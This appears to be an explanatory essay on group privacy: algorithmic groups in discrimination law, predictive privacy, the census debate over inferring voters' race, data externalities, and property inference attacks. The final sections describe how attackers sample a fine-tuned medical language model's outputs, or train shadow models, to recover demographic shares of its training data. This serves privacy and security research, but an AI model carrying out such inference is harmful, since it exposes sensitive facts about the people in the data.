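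Van der Sloot thinks the practical difficulties with group rights are serious but not decisive, because they come from current law, which can change. He leaves open whether the problem is more political than legal. Other scholars would keep privacy as a right of individuals but extend it to predictions about them drawn from other people's data, an idea called predictive privacy.

The case for a group right to privacy is strongest for organised collectives, provided that dissenting members keep their own rights. For ascribed categories, it seems safer to give associations limited powers to bring complaints than to let one official body speak for everyone in the category. For algorithmic groups, nobody can exercise a group right, so it adds little to a well-designed duty on the companies and governments that sort people into these groups.

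### Dog owners, browser users and discrimination law

Discrimination law already imposes such duties. It forbids employers from rejecting people because of their sex or ethnicity, and each rejected applicant can sue individually. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, concludes that this law mostly does not protect algorithmic groups.

Some of the groups Wachter considers are easy to describe, such as dog owners, video gamers or sad teenagers. Others have no ordinary description because software forms them from pixels in photographs or mouse movements. If membership closely tracks a protected trait, the law on indirect discrimination may already apply. For example, a rule against hiring part-time workers may be illegal because it mainly excludes women. Wachter is interested in groups that have no link to a protected trait. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination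 Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) likewise separates harm to protected groups from harm to unprotected ones.

Wachter's examples include employers who favour applicants who use Chrome over those who use Internet Explorer or Safari, lenders that consider how fast a borrower scrolls, and Dutch insurers that charge more for a flat numbered 4A. Several of her examples come from press reports from 2012 and 2013, so they show that companies have tried such criteria but not how common such criteria are now.

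European Union directives on discrimination contain fixed lists of protected grounds, and the EU's Court of Justice has refused to add to them. It ruled that obesity and chronic sickness are not grounds in themselves, though a resulting disability may be. *Parris* (2016) concerned a pension scheme that paid benefits to a surviving civil partner only if the partnership had begun before the employee turned 60. David Parris, a gay man, could not have met this condition because civil partnerships were not yet legal when he reached that age. The court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation taken separately, and refused to combine these two listed grounds into a new category. Given these rulings, the court is unlikely to add a group such as dog owners.

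Wachter also looks for a deeper reason to include them. Scholars have offered several explanations of why the law protects some traits and not others:

- People cannot change the trait, like their age, or should not have to, like their religion.
- The trait has nothing to do with merit.
- People with the trait have suffered lasting oppression or stigma.
- Society treats the trait as important across many parts of life.

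Dog owners do not fit well into any of these accounts of wrongful discrimination. They chose to have a dog, and they have no history of oppression. The irrelevance of dog ownership to a job does not make discrimination against them wrongful either, because private employers are generally free to use silly criteria, and software can find a correlation that makes almost anything appear relevant. A model also does not despise dog owners or consider them inferior, as a bigot would.

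Legislators can protect a group that has little history or social identity. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, for example, bars employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of people's genes. People with a genetic risk of illness may not know they have it, and most have never thought of themselves as a group, but the act protects them through rights that each person holds.

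### Artificial immutability

Wachter argues that algorithmic groups deserve protection because membership can work like a trait people cannot change. Discrimination law exists partly so that people can plan their lives and access education, jobs, credit and housing. Someone who knows that a university wants good grades can work for them, but someone whom a model has put in a hidden group has no comparable way to improve their chances. Wachter calls this artificial immutability and attributes it to five conditions.

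A loan applicant might encounter all of them. The bank might not reveal that it considers online behaviour (opacity), or it might say so without explaining what counts as good behaviour or how much it matters (vagueness). The model may change, so that a habit that helped last year hurts this year (instability). It may rely on things that people cannot control or do not notice themselves doing, such as eye movements in a video interview (involuntariness and invisibility). It may also sort applicants by a pattern that no human language has a word for, so they cannot plan to leave the group (lack of a social concept).

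Wachter thinks the criteria for important decisions should be stable, transparent, linked to the outcome by evidence or at least intuition, and ethically acceptable. She does not think transparency is enough, because an applicant who learns that software is tracking their eyes still does not know how they should move them, and may not be able to move them that way.

She proposes that legislators or judges treat artificially immutable groupings as discrimination law treats unchangeable traits, so that using them would be suspect without a good reason. She combines this with a "right to reasonable inferences", which she proposed earlier with Brent Mittelstadt. Before using a model for an important decision, an organisation would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for that decision, and whether the data and methods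 are accurate and reliable. People could challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards.

One objection is that artificial immutability covers nearly every classification. Most machine-learned scores are opaque to the people they describe, and many change over time. Fraud checks and hospital triage systems would qualify, as would many human judgements. For example, an interviewer's criterion of whether a candidate will "fit in" is vague and may change from day to day. If almost everything is artificially immutable, the label does little to distinguish unfair decisions from ordinary ones.

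Wachter's paper contains a partial answer. The theory is meant to establish only that people lack control, and it leaves open whether a given use is justified. For example, a university may select for intelligence even though applicants cannot choose how intelligent they are. This makes the theory less sweeping, but the result then depends mostly on the test of justification, and Wachter does not say how much opacity or instability should trigger that test, or how good the reasons must be. Limiting the theory to decisions about things like jobs, credit, housing and education would help, and would fit her reasons for wanting the protection.

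In other ways the theory covers too little. If an employer announced that it preferred applicants who used Chrome, the others could install it within minutes and would no longer be stuck in the wrong group. The criterion would then probably stop predicting anything, because everyone would use the same browser. Secrecy may make such a criterion both useful to the employer and unfair to applicants.

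The town's premiums are a harder case. The insurer can openly say that prices depend on the local rate of illness, a fairly stable criterion that the health department's figures support. Four of Wachter's five conditions are absent, and although residents may be unable to move, where they live is hardly involuntary in the way that eye movements are. She could object to the premiums only by relying on her requirement that criteria be ethically acceptable, which her theory covers least.

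Without legal reform, members of an algorithmic group usually have to show that their group is a proxy for a protected one. In the United States, they would often rely on disparate impact law, which covers practices that fall more heavily on a protected group, even unintentionally. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to make enforcing such rules a low priority. Banks (2026) calls for the opposite in a *Stanford Law Review Online* essay, arguing that AI will often reproduce racial disparities without any intent to discriminate. Even a stronger disparate impact law would not help rejected dog owners unless owning a dog correlated with race or another protected trait.

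## Whether inference from other people's data violates privacy

An employer that rejects dog owners because a model predicts they will quit early has not learned this from the applicants. It has learned it from earlier employees who owned dogs. Many scholars believe that this kind of inference can violate the privacy of the people it affects. Their argument has three premises:

1. Companies and governments can predict personal facts about someone from data that other people supplied.
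2. Such a prediction wrongs that person, or a group they belong to, in a way that counts as a violation of privacy.
3. Individual consent cannot prevent this, because the people who supply the data are often not the people it affects.

If all three are true, then protecting each person's own record protects only part of that person's privacy.

### Predicting people from likes and friends

The best-known early evidence comes from a study of Facebook users, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). Its 58,466 American volunteers had shared their profiles and the things they had "liked" on the site. The researchers compressed 55,814 different likes into 100 summary scores per person, fitted a model that linked these scores to traits such as politics and religion, and tested it on volunteers left out of the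 fitting.

The model learned from other people who had revealed both their likes and their traits, so it could predict a person's traits from likes alone, including ones that could look harmless. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the study labelled gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied mostly on popular likes, such as Britney Spears, that were somewhat more common among gay users. It might therefore still predict the sexual orientation of someone who avoided gay pages.

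Kosinski and colleagues reported that the model could tell gay men from straight men in 88% of cases, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. The first figure means that when the model compares one gay man with one straight man, it ranks them correctly 88% of the time. Picking out the gay men in a large group is much harder, because only 4.3% of the men in the study were labelled gay. A model with this score might classify 80% of gay men and 80% of straight men correctly. Among 1,000 such men, it would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men, so only about 15% of the men it flagged would be gay. That improvement on 4.3% would be useful to an advertiser, but in a country that punishes homosexuality, men flagged by mistake could be in as much danger as those flagged correctly.

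Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, asked whether a company needs a person's own data to predict what they will write. They collected posts by 927 Twitter users and by the 15 accounts each user mentioned most often, then estimated how often an ideal program could guess a user's next word. The limit was about 53% using the user's own earlier posts, and the posts of eight or nine contacts gave an equally high limit. Extrapolating to a larger circle of contacts, they put the limit at about 61% without the user's own posts and 64% with them. A platform could therefore keep about 95% of its potential accuracy in predicting the words of someone who had deleted their account.

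That 95% is a ceiling on guessing words, so we can infer little from it about how well a real program could predict someone's religion or health. Much of it also comes from the English language and the day's news. When the researchers substituted posts by people with no particular connection to the user, the limit was still about 51%, or four-fifths of the full figure. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a later study in which data on people who had merely visited the same places as someone sometimes predicted that person's behaviour better than data on a small number of friends.

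### What language models have changed

Kosinski's team needed thousands of people to reveal a trait before it could predict that trait in anyone else. A general-purpose language model has learned many patterns that predict traits from text by millions of strangers, so an attacker no longer has to collect examples or train a model.

An attacker may not need anything that the target wrote. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash descriptions of about 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. The model identified people's gender 76% of the time, though the sample was so lopsided that giving the same answer for every volunteer would have scored about 64%. It named their preferred party 42% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guesses based on national figures. Its estimates of age were off by less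 than one bracket on average, but it did no better than chance at picking the exact income bracket. Gemini 2.0 Flash was not the best model available at the time. On 100 short browsing sessions, GPT-5 identified gender 76% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 74% for human judges.

Models do better when they can read what people write. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that infers traits such as age, income and occupation from a person's posts. It succeeded 86.7% of the time on a benchmark of invented people and 84.6% on a second collection of posts. Some models can also find the posts on their own. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave web-browsing models only the usernames of people on X, formerly Twitter. They report moderate to high accuracy for age, gender, social class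 and politics.

Some of this success is probably guesswork. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) asked six systems, four of them language models, 128 questions about sixteen invented companies. Each system could have earned most of its score by always giving the most common answer, and guessing mattered even more in a similar test on sixteen invented people. Al Ameen therefore wants researchers to measure separately how much a person's public record reveals. But a guess based on the most common answer is also an inference from other people's data, and the insurer that raised premiums throughout a town made the same kind of guess.

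So the first premise holds better in some cases than in others. Predictions from other people's data are often accurate enough to make money across a large population, even when they are wrong about many individuals in it.

### The race of North Carolina's voters

In 2021 the two sides of the debate over whether such predictions violate privacy argued with each other directly. The US Census Bureau was preparing to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy, partly because its staff had run an experiment in which they rebuilt individual records from the published 2010 tables and used commercial databases to correctly determine the race of 17% of the people counted. In April the bureau released trial versions of the 2010 data with noise added.

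Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, mainly studied how the noise added to census data would affect the drawing of electoral districts. They also tested whether anyone could still predict a voter's race from their name and address. Their method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the racial mix of a census block with how common a surname is in each racial group. Suppose a block is 60% Black and 40% white, and a surname is twice as common among Black Americans as among white Americans. The odds that a resident with that surname is Black are then (60 × 2) to 40, or three to one, which is a 75% chance.

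The researchers predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, where the voter file includes self-reported race. When they used surnames, first names and middle names, their predictions were wrong for 10.0% of voters with the ordinary 2010 data and 9.9% with noisy data at an epsilon of 12.2. About 70% of the voters were white, so guessing "white" for everyone would have been wrong for about 30%.

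An epsilon of 12.2 is extremely weak protection, because it allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 200,000. An epsilon of 4.5 lowers that factor to 90 but increased the error only to 10.3%, so weak protection does not explain the result. The predictions depend on the make-up of whole neighbourhoods, which one person's census form hardly affects.

The first version of the paper concluded that the new data "may not provide universal privacy protection". Ten researchers, including several pioneers of differential privacy, replied in June with *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021), which returned to Dwork's example of smoking. Anyone who hears that Mr. S, aged 40, smokes can infer that he has a higher risk of cancer, but the studies behind that inference were done before he was born, so they cannot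 have violated his privacy. The researchers wrote that to conclude otherwise "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

On this view, inferring someone's race from their name and address is like inferring their cancer risk from the fact that they smoke. The census tables showed how names, places and race are related without exposing anyone's answers. The test showed that the protected data remained useful for the kind of statistics that differential privacy is meant to allow, not that the protection was flawed.

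Bun and colleagues add that the prediction is not really about the individual, since a voter who moves across the country may get a different one. This argument is less convincing, because a diagnosis also changes when the symptoms change and is still about the patient. The comparison with smoking is much stronger, because anyone who calls the voter predictions a violation has to explain why the cancer studies were not one.

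### Two ways to measure disclosure

Kenny and his co-authors revised their paper. In *Comment*, a 2022 reply to other critics, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues concede that accurate predictions do not violate differential privacy, but argue that the public may care instead about absolute disclosure risk, which is how confidently an outsider can infer a fact about someone once the data is public.

By this measure, the noisy census tables revealed a lot. Using surnames alone, the method misclassified 40.9% of North Carolina voters. Adding the noisy data produced with the bureau's final epsilon of 19.61 reduced that to 15.5%. When the researchers used full names, adding the census data changed the estimated probability of a voter's true race by an average factor of about 2 for white voters and 14 for Asian voters. Kenny and colleagues quote a report commissioned by the bureau in which JASON, a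 group of scientific advisers, concluded that the bureau should worry about what the tables let outsiders infer, since everyone already knows that everyone is supposed to be in the census.

The two sides were making different comparisons. Differential privacy compares the published tables with the tables as they would have been without one voter's record, and the prediction about that voter is almost the same in both cases. Absolute disclosure risk compares predictions made with the tables to predictions made without them, and these differ greatly. The cancer studies also made a large difference by this measure, because they left insurers far better informed about Mr. S. Anyone who uses the absolute measure therefore needs a further rule about which inferences are too revealing. Kenny and colleagues do not propose one, but they want officials to weigh the risk against the benefits of accurate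 data.

In this case the practical danger was small. North Carolina and five other southern states already publish the race of registered voters, about 40 million people in all, so no one needs an algorithm to infer it.

In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) agrees that allowing this kind of inference is a stated purpose of the census tables, but concludes that the bureau measured privacy badly and never showed that it needed differential privacy. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who supports the new system, accepts the distinction that Bun and colleagues draw but doubts that the public will. The bureau had presented the recovery of race for 17% of people as alarming, and its defenders were now dismissing more accurate predictions about a larger share of people as irrelevant.

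The dispute continued in 2024, after current and former census officials argued that rebuilding records is a disclosure but predicting race from names is not. In *Census officials must constructively engage with independent evaluations*, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because rebuilding records is itself a form of statistical inference.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved that nobody can guarantee both privacy and usefulness without making assumptions about the data. No definition of privacy can therefore settle on its own whether inference from other people's data violates privacy.

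Suppose an attacker wants to learn a secret, such as whether Bob has a disease, and starts with no idea of the answer. Suppose also that a data release is useful enough that readers can usually tell from it which of two possible databases is the real one. Bob's health could be linked to the databases so that he has the disease if the first is real and does not if the second is. The release would then give away his secret. No choice of noise can prevent this while keeping the release useful, so the publisher has to assume that no such link exists.

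Differential privacy's guarantee holds no matter how closely Bob's data resembles other people's, but it protects him less when the resemblance is close. Suppose Bob lives with nine relatives, and a very contagious disease infects either the whole household or nobody. Bob refuses to take part in a survey, but all his relatives answer, and a health agency publishes the number of cases among them with differential privacy at an epsilon of 1. The true count is either zero or nine. An attacker who concludes that the household is infected if the published figure is above 4.5, and uninfected otherwise, will be right about everyone in it, including Bob, more than 99% of the time.

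The agency has kept its promise to Bob perfectly, because his record was never in the data. It has also kept its promise to each of the nine relatives, though the guarantee is far weaker for all nine together. Yet most people would say that the agency had revealed Bob's infection, not merely done some science.

The link between smoking and cancer comes from data on a huge number of people and shows only that Mr. S is at higher risk, while the household figure comes from nine people and makes Bob's infection almost certain. The North Carolina predictions fall between these two cases because they rely on blocks that may contain only a few dozen residents. Bun and colleagues are right that inference in general cannot be a privacy violation, but their example does not show that every inference is as acceptable as the one about Mr. S.

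### The prediction gap

The German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff, by contrast, objects to organisations applying general knowledge, such as the fact that smokers get cancer more often, to one person. He does not object to learning such facts.

Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, points out that a statistical model gives only probabilities for an individual, such as a 70% chance that a customer is pregnant. A retailer that sends her advertisements for baby clothes treats the most likely answer as true. Mühlhoff calls this step from a fact about a population to a bet on a single person the prediction gap. In a 2023 paper, also called *Predictive privacy*, he applies it to the smoking example. Knowing that smoking and cancer go together in a population is different from betting that Alice in particular is more likely to develop cancer because she smokes.

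Under Mühlhoff's 2021 definition, an organisation violates someone's predictive privacy if it predicts sensitive information about them from many other people's data, does so without their knowledge or against their will, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect somebody's well-being or freedom. Groups can suffer such violations as well as individuals. The prediction does not have to be correct. A woman whose family wrongly concludes from a store's vouchers that she is pregnant may suffer as much as if they were right.

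The prediction gap describes well the case of an employer who rejects a candidate because a model predicts she will probably quit. It explains less about the insurer that doubled Gertrude's premium because she drinks coffee. As in the smoking example, the insurer bet that Gertrude in particular was at higher risk, but it did not bet that she would die that year. It estimated her chance of dying at 2% and charged her for that chance. If something is wrong with her premium, it is not that the insurer treated a probability as a certainty.

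The definition may also include too much. A doctor who treats an unconscious patient for a probable infection acts on a prediction from other patients' data, without the patient's knowledge, in a way that affects the patient's well-being. Mühlhoff's comments on the definition show that he means adverse decisions, which would exclude the doctor. But then the wrong depends on whether the decision hurts someone, and much of the explanation for it has to come from an account of unfair treatment rather than from privacy.

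Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) sets a more permissive standard. The right covers "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or threaten someone's reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. An organisation could make these inferences if it justified them beforehand. Wachter and Mittelstadt treat accuracy as part of what makes an inference reasonable. Mühlhoff replies that accuracy does not make it legitimate to treat people differently based on predictions, so even a well-supported inference can violate predictive privacy.

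The insurer could defend the town's premiums under the right to reasonable inferences by showing that the health department's figures were sound and relevant to the price of insurance. Under Mühlhoff's definition, its inferences would still violate the residents' privacy if they did not know what it was inferring about them. Mühlhoff even suggests there might be good reasons to give up predictive analytics completely. Doing so would prevent a great deal of harm, but it would also eliminate much of the work that medicine, fraud detection and disaster planning do now.

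### A dispute about harm or about a word

Much of the disagreement over the North Carolina voters is about the word "privacy". Both sides accept that outsiders can predict a voter's race, that the census noise has little effect on these predictions, and that the predictions are consistent with differential privacy. In their 2024 letter, Kenny and colleagues also agree that any system for protecting the census should allow statistical inference. Bun and colleagues claim that the Census Bureau does not betray a respondent by making it possible to predict their race, but they never claim that the prediction is harmless.

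Whether inference counts as disclosure still matters, because the law requires the bureau to protect the confidentiality of people's answers. If it counts, the bureau has to publish less, which hurts people who need accurate figures. If it does not, preventing harm falls to others, such as the regulators who enforce laws against discrimination in lending.

The dispute with Mühlhoff is partly about harm itself, as a voting rights case from New York State shows. In the East Ramapo school district, 35% of eligible voters were Black or Hispanic, but elections in which the whole district voted for every seat often produced an all-white school board. In the 2020 case, an expert used the same method to predict voters' race from their names and addresses, without asking them, and showed how different groups voted. The district then had to elect its board by wards. Taken literally, Mühlhoff's 2021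 definition would make this a violation of those voters' predictive privacy. The prediction helped Black and Hispanic voters get representation, but a lender could use the same prediction to avoid Black borrowers.

A little evidence suggests that ordinary people also care about who uses an inference and why. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their own conversations, such as health problems or tensions at work. The participants rated 215 inferences and reacted with curiosity more than distress. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps doing so. The sample was too small and too used to ChatGPT to represent the public. The participants were also judging inferences from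 their own words, which may bother people less than inferences from strangers' data.

So it seems better to judge most predictions by how people use them. The exception is a prediction like the one about Bob, which rests on so few people, or is so nearly certain, that making it amounts to reading his record. The word "privacy" clearly applies there. For the town's premiums or the rejected dog owners, "unfair treatment" is usually the clearer description. On this view, the second premise is true of some inferences but not all, though people harmed by the others may be wronged just as badly.

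### Why one person's consent is not enough

The third premise does not depend on the meaning of "privacy". People who call the problem unfairness still have to ask who should control it, and the usual answer in data protection is that each person should decide what happens to their own data.

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, because they can then apply what they learn to everyone who shares a feature. She distinguishes two kinds of relation that this creates, a vertical one between a person and the company that collects their data, and a horizontal one between that person and others who share the feature.

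To illustrate this, she describes a man who gives a company a picture of his tattoo and agrees to its terms. The picture helps train software that recognises such tattoos, and the authorities use the software to detain a second man as a suspected gang member because he has the same one. The legal test is whether the first man consented, and he did, but the second man had no say in that exchange. Paying the first man for his picture would not help the second. Neither would giving the first man a right to delete it, unless he chose to use that right to protect strangers with the same tattoo.

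Refusing to share data is also a weak defence if only some people refuse. Mühlhoff gives the example of Facebook users who state their sexual orientation. Even a small percentage of users is millions of people, enough to train a model that predicts the orientation of everyone else. The people who disclose this information, often because they feel they have nothing to hide, therefore determine what a company can infer about those who don't.

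Refusing to share data may do little to prevent inferences about a group. Suppose 9,000 of a town's 10,000 residents refuse to answer a health survey. If the other 1,000 are typical of the town, their answers can be used to estimate its rate of illness to within about 2 percentage points. If ill people are more likely to refuse, the estimate will be less accurate, but an insurer may still use it.

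People keep some control when a prediction depends on information about them. *GraphProfiler* cites the posts that support each prediction, and removing those posts reduced its success much more than removing the same number at random. A person with such a tool might hide a trait by deleting or rewriting a few posts. But they cannot delete the advertisements that Facebook chooses to show them, and few people would move house to change what can be inferred from their address.

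### How other people's choices lower the price of privacy

Economists call a deal's effect on people outside it an externality. In *Too Much Data* (2022), Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi and colleagues model a market in which a platform offers to buy people's data and each person's data reveals something about others.

In a hypothetical example, twins Ann and Beth have risks of an illness that correlate at 0.9. In the standard model, one twin's data removes a share of the uncertainty about the other's risk equal to the square of the correlation, or 81%. Each twin values complete privacy about her risk at $10 and loses that value in proportion to the uncertainty a buyer removes.

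If Beth sells her data, the buyer's uncertainty about Ann falls by 81%, and Ann loses $8.10 worth of privacy without doing anything. Keeping her own data secret would now protect only the remaining $1.90, so she will sell for as little as that. Beth reasons the same way about Ann. If both sell for $1.90, each gives up $10 worth of privacy and ends up $8.10 worse off than if neither had sold.

Now suppose that each twin's data is worth $3 to the buyer. If the twins' risks were unrelated, each would demand $10 and there would be no sale. Because their risks are related, the buyer gets $6 worth of data for $3.80. The twins lose a total of $16.20, while the buyer gains $2.20. Both sales are voluntary, but the low price understates how much the twins care about privacy. Researchers who find that people will give up their data for very little should therefore be careful before concluding that people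 do not value privacy.

This outcome depends on what each twin expects the other to do. If Ann is sure that Beth will refuse, selling would cost her $10, so she will turn down $1.90. Twins can make a pact, but millions of strangers who share a trait usually can't, which is one reason for the interest in data trusts that could bargain for many people at once. The problem shrinks when the correlation is weaker. At a correlation of 0.5, one twin's data removes only 25% of the uncertainty about the other, and each would hold out for at least $7.50. But a real platform may hold data on thousands of people who each resemble Ann a little, and their combined data can reveal as much about her as a twin's would.

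Acemoglu and colleagues suggest sending data through a trusted intermediary, which would remove whatever the data revealed about people who had not agreed to share. If Ann sold her data and Beth refused to sell hers, the buyer would receive only the part of Ann's data that revealed nothing about Beth.

### When shared knowledge helps

In medicine, better prediction often benefits the person concerned, although in the model it is always a loss. Patients who never joined a trial benefit from the drugs it tested only because their bodies resemble the participants'. Ann and Beth's resemblance, which costs them $16.20 in the model, would likewise help them if the buyer were looking for a cure.

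People deciding for themselves may also share too little data when it mainly helps others, just as they may share too much when it mainly hurts others. Suppose that joining a medical study would bring Ann $10 in better treatment and, because the twins are so similar, bring Beth $8.10. If joining costs Ann $12 in time and discomfort, she will stay out, even though the twins together would have gained $6.10. The intermediary that protects Beth from an advertiser would also remove the part of Ann's data that could have helped a doctor treat Beth.

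This reply does not refute the third premise, since in both cases each person's consent fails to take account of the others, but it weakens the idea that the remedy is more secrecy. Viljoen accepts this and argues for democratic decisions about which uses of data to allow. She compares two imaginary organisations that collect the same kind of data on household water use. Watercorp uses it for profit, and Waterorg uses it to manage a shared supply. A resident who looked only at what each organisation knows about their own household would have no reason to prefer either.

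## Attacks that recover facts about a population from a trained model

Suppose the members of Waterorg, Viljoen's imaginary manager of a shared water supply, vote not to publish the share of households that are behind on their bills. Waterorg then trains a chatbot on its customers' messages and puts it online. An outsider who uses the chatbot enough times may still be able to estimate that share, even if the chatbot never repeats a customer's message.

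Property inference, also called distribution inference, uses a trained model to work out a fact about its training data as a whole. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, distinguish it from attacks on individuals. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a model was trained on the records of patients with an infectious disease, finding that someone's record was included reveals that the person had the disease. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of someone's record and tries to fill in the rest. In property inference, the attacker wants a figure such as the share of patients who are women, so the attack can succeed without revealing anything about a particular patient. In a narrower version, which *QuanText* (2026) calls property existence inference, the attacker tests only whether any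 of the training data has the property.

### A guessing game with two populations

Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, define property inference as a game between a trainer and an attacker. One of their examples concerns a company's email. Both players know roughly what the company's email looks like, and the attacker wants to decide whether 80% of it is negative in tone or only 50%. The game has four steps:

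1. The trainer flips a coin to choose one of the two mixes.
2. The trainer draws a set of emails from a population with that mix.
3. The trainer trains a spam filter on these emails and gives the attacker access to it.
4. The attacker guesses which mix the trainer chose.

An attacker who could do this near the end of a financial quarter might learn that the company was doing badly. If b is the result of the coin flip, 0 or 1, and b̂ is the attacker's guess, the attacker's advantage is

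|Pr[b̂ = 1 given b = 1] − Pr[b̂ = 1 given b = 0]|.

This score is 0 for someone who guesses at random and 1 for someone who is always right. The correct answer depends on the population the emails came from, not on which emails the trainer drew. Replacing any one email would make almost no difference, so a harm from the attack would usually pass the test for group harm.

The game is simpler than many real attacks would be, since an attacker may want to estimate the share directly and may not have two candidates in mind. A high success rate can also be unimpressive, because it is easy to tell two very different populations apart. Suri and Evans therefore calculate how many records an attacker would have to draw at random from the training population to do equally well. For an attacker who estimates a share p, the number is

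p(1 − p) / error²,

which is the ordinary formula for sampling error, rearranged. If the true share is 50%, an estimate that is 5 percentage points off is worth 100 records, and one that is 1 point off is worth 2,500.

Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues described the first attack of this kind in 2013, recovering facts such as the accents of the speakers in a speech recogniser's training data. Later researchers attacked neural networks and image generators, often by training "shadow models" on data whose make-up they knew, then training another program to detect how that make-up affected the models.

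Many of the early attacks were weak. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that in most settings the best of them revealed no more about the population than one or two of its records would have. The paper introduces an attack that compares the target's predictions with those of shadow models. On a model that predicted surgical procedures from Texas hospital records, the new attack could tell whether 50% or 20% of the patients in the training data were women in 89% of cases, while three older attacks did no better than chance. Because the two populations are so different, about two records would be enough to match that accuracy. On a model trained on X-rays of hands, the attack was right 99.9% of the time, which would take about 20 records to match.

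A property of the training data can leak even if it is unrelated to the model's task. One of the older attacks, which inspects a model's internal numbers, was tried on software that detects whether a person's mouth is open. In 92% of cases, the attack could tell whether 50% or 20% of the people in the training photographs had wavy hair.

### Medical chatbots

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested property inference on language models. They took three small open models that could already write general text (Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3) and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on ChatDoctor, a collection of conversations in which patients describe their symptoms and doctors reply.

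For one test, they built training sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. For another, they used 50,000 conversations and tried to recover the shares that concerned mental disorders (5.1%), digestive disorders (12.7%) and childbirth (10.6%). They trained some models to predict whole conversations, as in a program that helps both patients and doctors write, and others to predict only the doctor's answer to a patient's message, as in a question-answering service.

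The simpler of their two attacks samples the model's outputs, so anyone who can send the model prompts can carry it out. The attacker gives the model an opening, such as a patient greeting a doctor and mentioning a medical question, and has it complete the text 2,000 times, then repeats this with two other openings. Another language model labels each invented patient as female, male or unclear, and the attacker calculates the share of women among those labeled female or male.

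The word-frequency attack requires more knowledge. The attacker needs similar conversations from another source and must know how the owner trained the model. The attacker trains at least 35 shadow models on conversations with known shares of women and counts how often each model uses words such as "his", "her" and "ovaries". The attacker then trains another program to predict the share of women from these word frequencies and applies it to the target model.

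The table gives the average errors for Llama-3, in percentage points. The last row shows the error from always guessing 50% without using the model.

| | 30% female | 50% female | 70% female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations, sampling outputs | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Whole conversations, word frequency | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Answers only, sampling outputs | 23.6 | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| Answers only, word frequency | 8.3 | 7.3 | 10.7 |
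| Always guessing 50% | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |

Sampling outputs worked very well on models trained on whole conversations. By Suri and Evans's formula, an estimate 1.3 points off a true share of 50% is equivalent to seeing about 1,500 records, nearly a quarter of the training set. 500 outputs were enough to bring the error below 2 points. On models trained only on answers, the same attack was slightly worse on average than always guessing 50%, while the word-frequency attack was somewhat better. Asking Llama-3 directly for the percentage produced errors of 4 to 20 points.

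The difference probably arises because the models learn to imitate different text. Patients often reveal their sex in their own messages, for instance by mentioning a pregnancy. A model trained on whole conversations learns to write such messages about as often as they occur in the data, so the patients it generates resemble the real ones. A model trained only on answers does not learn to write as a patient, so it relies more on its earlier general training when it generates one. Before fine-tuning, about 63% of the patients Llama-3 generated were female, which may be why the error was largest when the true share was 30%.

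Huang and colleagues sampled Llama-3's outputs to estimate what share of its training conversations were about particular illnesses. For mental disorders, the estimate was off by 0.6 percentage points when the model was trained on whole conversations and 1.4 when it was trained only on the doctors' answers. For digestive disorders, the error was 1.8 points in both cases. The researchers suspect that training only on answers still reveals these shares because doctors' answers usually discuss the illness too.

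Childbirth was harder to estimate, with errors of 4.6 and 7.7 points on a true share of 10.6%. Before fine-tuning, only 0.3% of the conversations Llama-3 generated were about childbirth, so its output started especially far from the fine-tuning data. Huang and colleagues speculate that safety training had made the model less likely to write about sensitive subjects such as pregnancy and abortion.

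The word-frequency attack also depends on what the attacker knows. When Huang and colleagues attacked an answers-only version of Llama-1 with shadow models built from Llama-3, the error for true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 percentage points to 20, which is no better than always guessing 50%.

### Other models and other secrets

Even training on whole texts does not always reveal much. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned another model, Qwen 2.5, on medical calculation problems, then tried to recover the share that used a certain formula for kidney function. The true share was 3%, 5% or 7%. Both attacks were off by about 1 percentage point, barely better than always guessing 5%, which would be off by 1.3 points.

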